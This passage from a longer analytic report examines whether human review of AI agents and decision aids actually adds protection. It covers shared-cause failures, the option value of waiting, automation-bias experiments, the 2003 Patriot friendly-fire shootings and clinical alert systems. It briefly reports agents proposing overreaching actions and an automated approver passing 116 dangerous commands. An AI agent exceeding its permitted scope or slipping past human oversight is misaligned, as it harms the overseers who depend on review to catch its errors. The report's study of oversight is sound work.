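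This is a shared-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once because they depend on the same faulty input or condition. Adding a fourth reviewer who used the same database would stop almost none of the 80. A fourth who worked from recent aerial images, and also missed 10%, would stop 72, as long as the labels on the images didn't come from the database. Time pressure is a shared condition that can have the same effect, since three reviewers with twenty seconds each may all skip the same check.

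Engineers once hoped to avoid the problem in software by having separate teams write several versions of a program and having the versions vote on each answer. Butler and Finelli worked through a case with three versions, each failing once in a million runs. At one run a second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about 1 in 100 million if the versions fail independently. If they don't, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100. No practical amount of testing can show that two versions almost never fail together.

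Experiments have contradicted the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. In the best known, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than that assumption predicts. Littlewood and Strigini explain that programmers make similar mistakes and that some inputs are hard for everybody, so when one version fails, the next is more likely to fail too. Several versions were still better than one, but by much less than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest.

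People and models may also find the same cases hard. In Anthropic's study, the automated approver let through 116 dangerous commands. If the human testers had caught these at the same rate as other dangerous commands, they would have rejected about 16, but they rejected 6. The numbers are small and the study wasn't designed to test this, but the result suggests that a person adds less to an automated check than separate tests of the two would imply.

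### What waiting is worth

If an agent's error rate is uncertain and extra reviewers may share its mistakes, it can make sense to wait and find out more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper the same year, worked out when waiting makes sense if a choice is irreversible and its results are uncertain. Arrow and Fisher's example was whether to log a virgin redwood forest before anyone knows what it is worth. Logging cannot be undone, so preserving the forest has an extra value because it leaves both choices open. Economists call this option value or quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision "should be adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails".

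Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets the argument out in two periods. If A is the later benefit of having acted and B the later benefit of having held back, then:

Option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. In the first term, a person learns the truth and then picks the better course, while in the second, the person must pick the course that looks better on average before learning the truth. The first term can never be smaller than the second. This doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so even a commander who cares only about average results should count the difference.

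A hypothetical truck has a 90% chance of carrying weapons and a 10% chance of carrying civilians. In arbitrary units, a correct strike is worth 10, a wrong one is worth −60, and holding fire is worth 0. Striking now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60, or 3 on average, so a commander who had to choose immediately would strike. If a drone could find out within an hour what the truck was carrying, the commander could wait, strike only if it held weapons, and expect 9. The option value of waiting is therefore 9 − 3, or 6. If the only drawback of waiting is that the truck may drive away, waiting is better unless the chance of losing it is above two in three.

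Ben Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gave the corresponding rule for business investment, which is that a firm should commit only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

According to OECD's *Quasi-option value*, waiting brings no gain if it cannot resolve the uncertainty. If the drone cannot see inside the truck, the commander will know no more after waiting an hour. Similarly, in human review, an officer who rereads the agent's summary gains little, while one who can task another sensor or phone someone who knows the area may learn enough to change the decision. By this reasoning, an approval step justifies its delay only if the reviewer can find out more, or at least notice what the agent overlooked.

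### When waiting kills

In many lethal decisions, waiting can itself do irreversible harm, whereas a forest left standing will still be there next year. A missile-defence crew that holds fire while it checks a radar track may lose its only chance to intercept. A patient with sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, can die while a doctor waits for a clearer test result. Sunstein makes the general point that both waiting and acting can have irreversible effects, using climate policy as his example. Delay may allow irreversible warming, but money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered, and switching to nuclear power brings its own irreversible risks.

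The harm formula omits such losses because it counts only wrong actions. They can be included by adding a second term, N × (1 − p) × f × D, where f is the share of correct actions that review blocks or delays for too long, and D is the loss each time. In the worked example without repair, raising the share of errors caught from 13.6% to 95.7% prevents about 82 lasting errors. Suppose the stricter review also blocks 99 of the 9,900 correct actions, or 1%. Whether refusal is the cautious choice depends on whether people can undo it. The stricter review would be a bad exchange for the missile-defence crew, because a missed interception may be as deadly as a wrong shot. It would be a good one for strikes on supply depots that will still be there tomorrow, because staff can propose a depot again.

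People working without AI also make mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the sophistication that protects a force from its enemy also makes the system more likely to fail. They add that where people are known to fail often, as in some surgery, a moderately dependable robot could lower the overall risk. Advocates of military AI can fairly ask for the same comparison with human analysts, who may be tired or using outdated maps. A wrong strike is just as final whether a person or an AI proposed it, so irreversibility does not favour the human. But the comparison requires error rates for both, measured under similar conditions, and Shoker and Dorsey judge the public evidence that AI systematically reduces civilian casualties to be poor and contested.

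"Stop and ask" is a sound default only where pausing does less harm than the error it might prevent. A doctor who suspects sepsis can start antibiotics and stop them if the tests come back clear, so acting first can keep more options open than waiting. In missile defence, letting a missile through and shooting down an airliner may both be irreversible. Commanders then have to decide in advance how much doubt they will accept before firing, because the crew may have no time to ask.

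## Do people supervise machines better when lives are at stake?

Psychologists have found little sign that high stakes alone make people better at checking a machine, though some kinds of training and design do help. Their studies date back to the 1980s and mostly tested students and pilots. They answer only parts of the question of whether an officer with training, a legal duty and responsibility for lives would read an agent's permission requests more carefully than the many programmers who skim them.

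### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask the same people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. She cited research in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happened. A reviewer's attention can therefore lapse even when they care a great deal about the result.

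Better machines can make this worse, because reviewers then see errors less often. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people over-relied more on an aid that was always highly accurate than on one whose accuracy varied. In the harm formula, a lower agent error rate (p) can reduce the share of errors that reviewers catch (c). Suppose an agent gets 1% of 10,000 actions wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, so 40 get through. If a new model halves the error rate, but reviewers come to trust it and catch only 20% of its errors, 40 still get through.

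Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or its lack of a warning, over other evidence. It leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, as when an officer overlooks a clinic that the software did not flag. It also leads to errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, as when an officer approves a strike on a building that the software labeled a barracks but other reports described as a school.

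People can also trust a machine too little. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse", which often follows repeated false alarms. Disuse can also be fatal. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

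Bainbridge also noted that people lose skills they do not use. Operators usually have to take over from a machine when something abnormal is happening, so they need more skill than usual after a long period with less practice. Time pressure adds to the difficulty, because someone with a few seconds can accept or reject a recommendation but can't look for evidence against it.

### Experiments on stakes and duty

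Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people with and without an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them also had the aid, a computer that announced events and recommended responses. It failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another 6. The students knew that the computer could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

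According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the computer also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map would have shown the mistake, and only one student followed none.

Students with the computer still did better overall, handling about 89 of the 100 events correctly, against 84 for those without it. They did better on routine events but worse on events the computer failed to announce. By these figures, the computer's advantage on routine events disappears if missing an unannounced event is about five times as bad as mishandling a routine one, even before counting the wrong instructions.

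In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member did not reduce either kind of error, nor did telling students that they must verify every recommendation or putting the word "Verify" on the screen. Students who had learned about automation bias beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training, but they were no better at noticing unannounced events. A military therefore can't assume that a second approver or a warning banner will reduce these errors.

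Skitka then varied the stakes directly. In one study, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft with a failing engine. The flight computer indicated that one engine was failing, and the gauges indicated that it was the other. The students made 18 choices, in which Skitka varied the reliability of each source and the distance to the nearest airport. They mostly followed the more reliable source, and the distance made no difference.

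In another study, 61 students had to decide whether to shut down a nuclear reactor when the computer and the gauges disagreed about whether it was overheating. Students who read that failing to shut it down could release radiation were more inclined to shut it down, even when the less reliable source recommended it. This can be sensible, since a blackout does less harm than a radiation leak, but it is not the same as checking the evidence more carefully. Fear of a terrible outcome could make an officer hold fire or shoot sooner, depending on which outcome the officer has in mind. However, the students were only answering a questionnaire, and real danger may affect people differently.

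A sense of professional duty has a better record, though it is hard to create on demand. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in simulated flights. Making pilots accountable for their performance did not improve it, but pilots who said they felt personally accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This suggests that feeling responsible can help even when being formally held responsible does not. However, the researchers did not assign that feeling at random, so pilots who were already more careful may simply have been more likely to report it.

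Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the wider research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. Complacency, by which they meant poor monitoring of automation, appeared mainly when people had several tasks competing for their attention, as staff in a busy operations centre do. Practice alone did not remove complacency.

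### Cadets, the public and newer AI

Most early experiments used simple cockpit automation, while more recent studies have tested military tasks and generative AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person saw partly or wholly obscured aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. Most then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as well tested or still in testing.

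People changed their answer 23% of the time when they received advice. Those who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of switching after advice from an AI. The chance peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. People who did well in the practice rounds also switched less often.

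Switching to the advice is only a rough measure of automation bias, because switching is right when the advice is correct. People switched more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds always came last and could have both less time and a worse view, so the study cannot isolate the effect of time pressure.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's. The researchers had considered that cadets might lean on AI because they expect to fight at speed, but the results favoured their opposing prediction, that training might teach cadets when to doubt it.

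This is some of the best evidence that military training helps, but it has clear limits. The cadets volunteered for a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, too short to test vigilance over a long shift, and nobody was in danger. The public had taken the test by mid-2023, so the cadets had nearly two more years to get used to chatbots. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training caused the difference.

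*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that compared human-AI combinations with people and AI working separately. On average, the combinations did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (Hedges' g = −0.23). Combining them brought gains where people alone outperformed the AI and losses where the AI alone was better.

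Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update covering only generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *AutoAnalysis*, 2026). People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction, and the human audits were small, so some of the underlying numbers may be wrong. The pattern is the same as in 2024, though, even though almost all the studies were different.

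Both sides of the debate over military AI can use these results. An analyst with AI will probably outperform an analyst without it. But if the AI is already more accurate than its reviewer, the reviewer may overrule it when it is right, and the team may do worse than the AI would alone. The results don't settle whether an armed force should remove the reviewer, because the averages mix speed, accuracy and creative quality, and don't measure how often a person stops a rare disaster. A force may also want a person to make the decision for legal or moral reasons, even if that makes decisions somewhat less accurate.

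The newer studies change the earlier conclusions only a little. They give some reason to think that military education helps people judge advice better, and they show that generative AI has not solved the problem of combining people with machines. None of them followed officers through a long shift in which an agent was nearly always right.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The US Army's Patriot batteries come closer to a field test. Patriot is a ground-based system whose radar and computer detect and classify aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only after an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

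The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March 2003. As it began its descent, Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew checked for a signal from the aircraft's identification transponder and got none. They had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), and they fired in self-defence. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the aircraft was destroyed three minutes after the wrong classification.

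British investigators found that the army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats, but not those specific to Iraq or how to recognise a false alarm. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Even a more careful crew would have had little information to identify the aircraft. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without warning its crew. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification signal, and its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. The crew carried out its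 review as intended but approved the wrong target. US Central Command found no negligence because the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, the American Forces Press Service (2004) reported.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders added another check by keeping launchers on standby to allow themselves a second look before anything fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this check failed. Hawley, an army psychologist who had studied Patriot since the late 1970s, led the army's research into the human causes of the shootings. Radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare for a possible engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it became ready. The interceptor searched for the missile, found a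 US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it.

The extra check depended on the officer knowing which mode the batteries were in, and he either did not know or forgot in the rush. An approval step protects people only if the person approving understands what the approval will cause.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of these missiles caused damage or deaths. But over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The board found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. It concluded that this approach suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for airspace crowded with friendly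 aircraft.

With 4,000 friendly flights for every real missile, about half of the computer's missile warnings would be false even if it mistook only one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile. A crew that had trained only on real attacks would see no reason to doubt any of them. Of the 11 engagements US Patriot units actually made, 2 (18%) were against friendly aircraft.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces the crews' over-reliance to decisions that others had made years earlier. Tests had shown that the software misclassified aircraft, but that information did not reach crew training. The army's own inquiry criticised "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating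 on ballistic missiles had also left officers less able to keep track of everything else in the air.

The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Few jobs have higher stakes or a clearer duty, yet the crews still had the problem that Bainbridge had described twenty years earlier.

### When review adds protection

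In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025), Lauren Kahn, a co-author of the West Point study, agrees that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. But she thinks armed forces could overtake the commercial sector in managing AI's risks. They control how their people train, test equipment and follow doctrine far more closely than most companies do, and they have decades of experience with automated weapons.

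Some of Hawley's examples support her, such as nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks, where crews do dangerous work with very few accidents. Patriot units did not meet that standard, and Hawley said in 2017 that they still didn't. After the 1991 Gulf War, the army cut training and used less experienced crews because Patriot seemed to have performed well. Routine reassignments also moved people on before they became proficient. An armed force has the means to supervise machines well, but it has to keep funding them during long periods when nothing goes wrong.

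Sending reviewers fewer cases can make better use of their attention. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy let the AI decide those cases and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. People also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. Designers therefore have to plan for under-reliance as well as over-reliance.

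In targeting, an agent with outdated data may be confident and wrong, and under this policy the reviewer would never see the error. A military could instead choose cases for review by how much harm a mistake would do, or by whether separate sources disagree. Reviewers would still need information to check each case against, since people in Yan's study approved nearly half of the overreaching actions that a model referred to them.

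Practice on known errors also helps, but only to a point. Skitka's students followed fewer wrong instructions once they knew about automation bias. Hawley reports that after 2003, the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". The army added incidents like those in Iraq to its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. In later tests, crews still made similar mistakes, especially when they faced unscripted events they had not trained for. This is a particular problem for AI agents, because the Department of War's 30-day target for new models would leave crews little time to learn how each one fails.

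The evidence is stronger for giving people independent information, provided that they see it. In Skitka's flight task, students had accurate gauges but often failed to look at them. In the paper scenarios, where they saw the gauge readings and the computer's advice together, along with the reliability of each, the bias towards the computer disappeared. Skitka concluded that people had failed to check the gauges rather than dismissed them. A targeting screen could likewise show a recent image or a contradictory report next to the agent's recommendation, instead of behind a link. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people and AI did better where they handled different parts of a task, though their analysis cannot show that dividing the work caused the better results.

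Reviewers also need the authority to refuse, though the evidence for this comes mostly from individual cases. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, but their training discouraged it. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from its own controllers. Patriot units launched nothing more during the campaign, so they shot down no more friendly aircraft. But no more Iraqi ballistic missiles came either, and Hawley points out that there is often too little time to ask permission to fire at one. The authority to refuse can also do harm when the machine performs better than the person. Kahn notes that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the controls during a catapult launch, because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

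*Human-AI Teaming* (2021), a US National Academies review written particularly with military operations in mind, concluded that AI would remain too brittle to work alone in many complex and new situations, so people would have to manage it carefully. Much of the review describes research still needed at the time on how to help people do that. AI has improved a great deal since then, but the 2026 meta-analysis suggests that the methods for combining it with people have not kept pace.

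Human review is therefore most likely to add protection when reviewers have evidence that the agent did not use, enough time to examine it, recent practice at spotting that agent's mistakes, and commanders who accept a refusal. Reviewers must also know exactly what their approval will do. When an attack comes too fast for this kind of review, people have to use their judgment earlier, when deciding where the system may operate and what it may treat as a threat.

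## What does the record of clinical decision support show?

Clinicians have worked for decades with software that warns them about potentially fatal mistakes, and they often learn within weeks what happened to the patient. Medicine therefore has much better data than armed forces do on how people use a machine's advice. Clinicians override many sound warnings and accept some bad recommendations, but in several studies they made better decisions with the software than without it. It is harder to show that patients recovered sooner or lived longer as a result.

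### How an alert reaches a clinician

The simplest alerts follow a fixed rule. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software checks the drug against the patient's other prescriptions. If the combination is dangerous, the software shows a warning, and the doctor can cancel the order or override the warning.

Other alerts come from prediction models that run in the background. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals use, scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold.

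Newer tools use language models. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, AI Consult, which is used at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya. AI Consult checks the clinician's notes each time the clinician finishes a section. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician may ignore. A red pop-up marks a serious problem, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but can leave the plan unchanged. Penda considered running the check only when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

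Clinicians override a large share of alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews research on prescribing alerts. Across the studies, prescribers overrode between about half and nearly all of the alerts. The share of overrides that experts considered appropriate ranged from under a third to all.

Overriding a drug-interaction alert can be appropriate, for instance if the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 of these alerts from primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Clinicians overrode 60% of them, even though the system already left out many unimportant warnings. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides and judged 68.2% appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood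 pressure.

If the same proportions held for every override in the study, about 4,700 would have been inappropriate. That estimate is probably too high, because the researchers sampled only the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often. They also counted risks, not injuries. Still, the study shows that an override rate, like the approval rates of coding agents, is hard to interpret until someone examines individual cases.

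### Searching for sepsis

Sepsis alerts are harder to get right than drug alerts because they must predict a condition that only a few percent of patients develop. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients* (2021). The model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about one in eight flagged patients had the condition.

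Epic's first sepsis model performed very differently across hospitals in outside tests. A common measure of such models is the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in those tests.

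The results may have been poor partly because the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the score partly reflected the judgment it was supposed to improve. A targeting model could have a similar flaw if it treated earlier surveillance of a building as evidence that the building was hostile.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed its use in 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. It outperformed the first version at all four, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. To compare the sites, the researchers chose thresholds at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At those thresholds, 13% to 26% of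 flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version.

Most of the sepsis model's alerts at Michigan were false because sepsis is rare. About 41 of every 1,000 patients in the analysis had sepsis, and the model caught about 25 of them. It also flagged 17% of the other 959, or about 163 people. Staff who checked all 188 flagged patients would find 25 cases of sepsis and miss 16. Patriot crews faced the same problem of rare targets in 2003, when friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

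The figures also don't account for a gap in coverage. Epic advises against relying on scores in the first hour of care if no blood count is available, and 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases met the criteria during that gap. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a threshold that works at one hospital could fail badly at another. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients.

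Hospitals have reason to tolerate many false alarms. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality, while a false alarm mainly takes up staff time and attention.

The 2026 study did not measure whether Epic's alerts saved lives. More encouraging evidence comes from TREWS, a sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins University. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied it at five hospitals, where it monitored 590,736 patients. They analysed the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. Patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours had a risk of dying in hospital 3.3 percentage points lower than the others, after adjustment for how ill they were.

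That is a large difference, but clinicians were not randomly assigned to respond quickly. They may have confirmed clearer cases sooner, or had more time on quieter wards, and those patients might have done better anyway. The analysis also covered only patients who had sepsis, so it does not measure the effects of false alarms. The result is consistent with early warnings saving lives when someone acts on them, but does not prove it.

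### A block that worked too well

When clinicians override too many warnings, a hospital can make some warnings much harder to override. Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) tested this with 1,981 clinicians in Philadelphia. Their alert warned against combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, says the combination exposes patients to severe bleeding risks. One group met a nearly absolute block, which they could usually get past only by calling the pharmacy. The other group continued with standard practice.

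The block sharply reduced reordering. Clinicians who faced it did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2% of 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of 148 alerts in the other group. But after six months the university's review board stopped the trial because four patients had not received one of the two drugs when they needed it. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reported that none of the four patients was harmed.

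The four treatment delays amount to about 2% of the 194 alerts. The trial counted reorders instead of bleeding, so it does not show whether the block prevented enough harm to outweigh the delays. The researchers could identify the patients whose treatment was delayed, but not those whom the block had saved from a haemorrhage. A safety board that sees only the harms may well be right to stop a trial, though it could also be giving up a larger benefit.

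The block failed those four patients because its rule applied to a pair of drugs regardless of why the patient needed them. A hard limit is safest when the action is wrong in almost every case. If urgent exceptions are legitimate, people need a fast way to reach someone who can lift the limit, and the organisation has to look for harm caused by refusals as well as by approvals. For example, a rule against firing an air-defence battery over a hospital would protect patients from falling debris, but it would also stop the battery from intercepting a missile aimed at the hospital.

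### How experts respond to wrong advice

Clinicians who override good warnings may still accept bad recommendations. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives the results:

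| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the best group got more than half of these cases wrong. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made them wrong in 30% of cases, an error rate that would make for a poor product. A tool that made fewer errors would mislead radiologists less often overall, but each error might be more likely to mislead them.

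Training in AI does not fully protect doctors from its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions for one randomly chosen group. About 70% of participants consulted it, and the group with the planted errors scored significantly lower than the other group.

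Physicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. In 2024, Goh, Gallo and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared physicians who had access to a language model with physicians who used only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

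A more recent study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), gave 46 physicians dermatology questions. Each physician answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answers, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

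Physicians were much less likely to resist bad advice when a citation seemed to support it. When the AI was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether the sources supported the AI, so the questions in the second group may have been harder.

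The result complicates the advice from Skitka's experiments to show evidence next to a recommendation. Her gauges worked independently of the computer, whereas Chanda's AI retrieved its own sources. An agent that chooses the images shown with its proposed target could likewise make a mistake more persuasive. Showing the agent's reasoning may not help much either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the reasoning behind misleading answers did not reduce the effect of those answers.

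However, physicians can sometimes improve on weak advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first tested a treatment model on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations were better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but not in some kinds of complex case, where doctors most need help. The researchers then gave six complex cases, for which an expert panel had already rated the possible treatments, to 228 critical care physicians.

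The model's single recommendation was the best treatment in 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, often by adjusting a poor recommendation to a nearby dose. Without AI, they chose the best treatment 47.1% of the time, so the advice may have helped, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Other physicians saw two or three options to consider. They chose the best treatment 47.9% of the time, almost the same as without AI, and tended to choose the listed options whether those were good or bad. This matters for military agents that give commanders a menu, because choosing among several options feels like independent judgment even though the agent decided what to list. The physicians had no real patient and chose to spend a median of under two minutes per case, so the result supports testing menus but isn't enough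 to reject them.

Long use of AI can also affect how well people work without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to help doctors find growths in the bowel. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become a fatal cancer if missed, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, and workload or the mix of patients may also have changed, but this is the kind of decline that Bainbridge predicted.

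### When the AI checks the clinician

At Penda, the clinician writes the plan and AI Consult checks it for mistakes, so the clinician has thought about the case before seeing any advice. In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits and had 108 physicians rate a sample of the notes without knowing which clinicians had used AI. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

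The software needed managers' help to achieve this. In the first month, clinicians often left serious problems uncorrected after a red alert, even though Penda found that most of the alerts were good. Managers then coached them individually and showed them how they compared with colleagues. Over the study, the share of visits that triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians were learning from the tool instead of losing skills. They may also have learned to write notes that did not trigger alerts.

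OpenAI, whose model runs AI Consult, funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the notes. Patients treated with the tool's help were not significantly more likely to say they felt better.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) measured patients' health directly in a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, which followed 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Experts did rate the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly.

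Clinicians in the trial also left much good advice unused. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 91.8% mostly or definitely sound. Clinicians followed 19.5% fully and 57.3% partly, and ignored the rest. The panel judged the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of all cases. The trial lacked the extra pressure to use the tool that Penda had applied in the earlier study, which may be one reason the benefits were smaller.

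Individual patients can benefit even when an average barely changes. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a clinician named Njeri heard a whooshing sound in an infant's heart. She credited AI Consult with helping her catch something she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Cases like this are too rare to show up clearly in a trial of this size. Six patients died during the study, and the researchers estimated they would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions.

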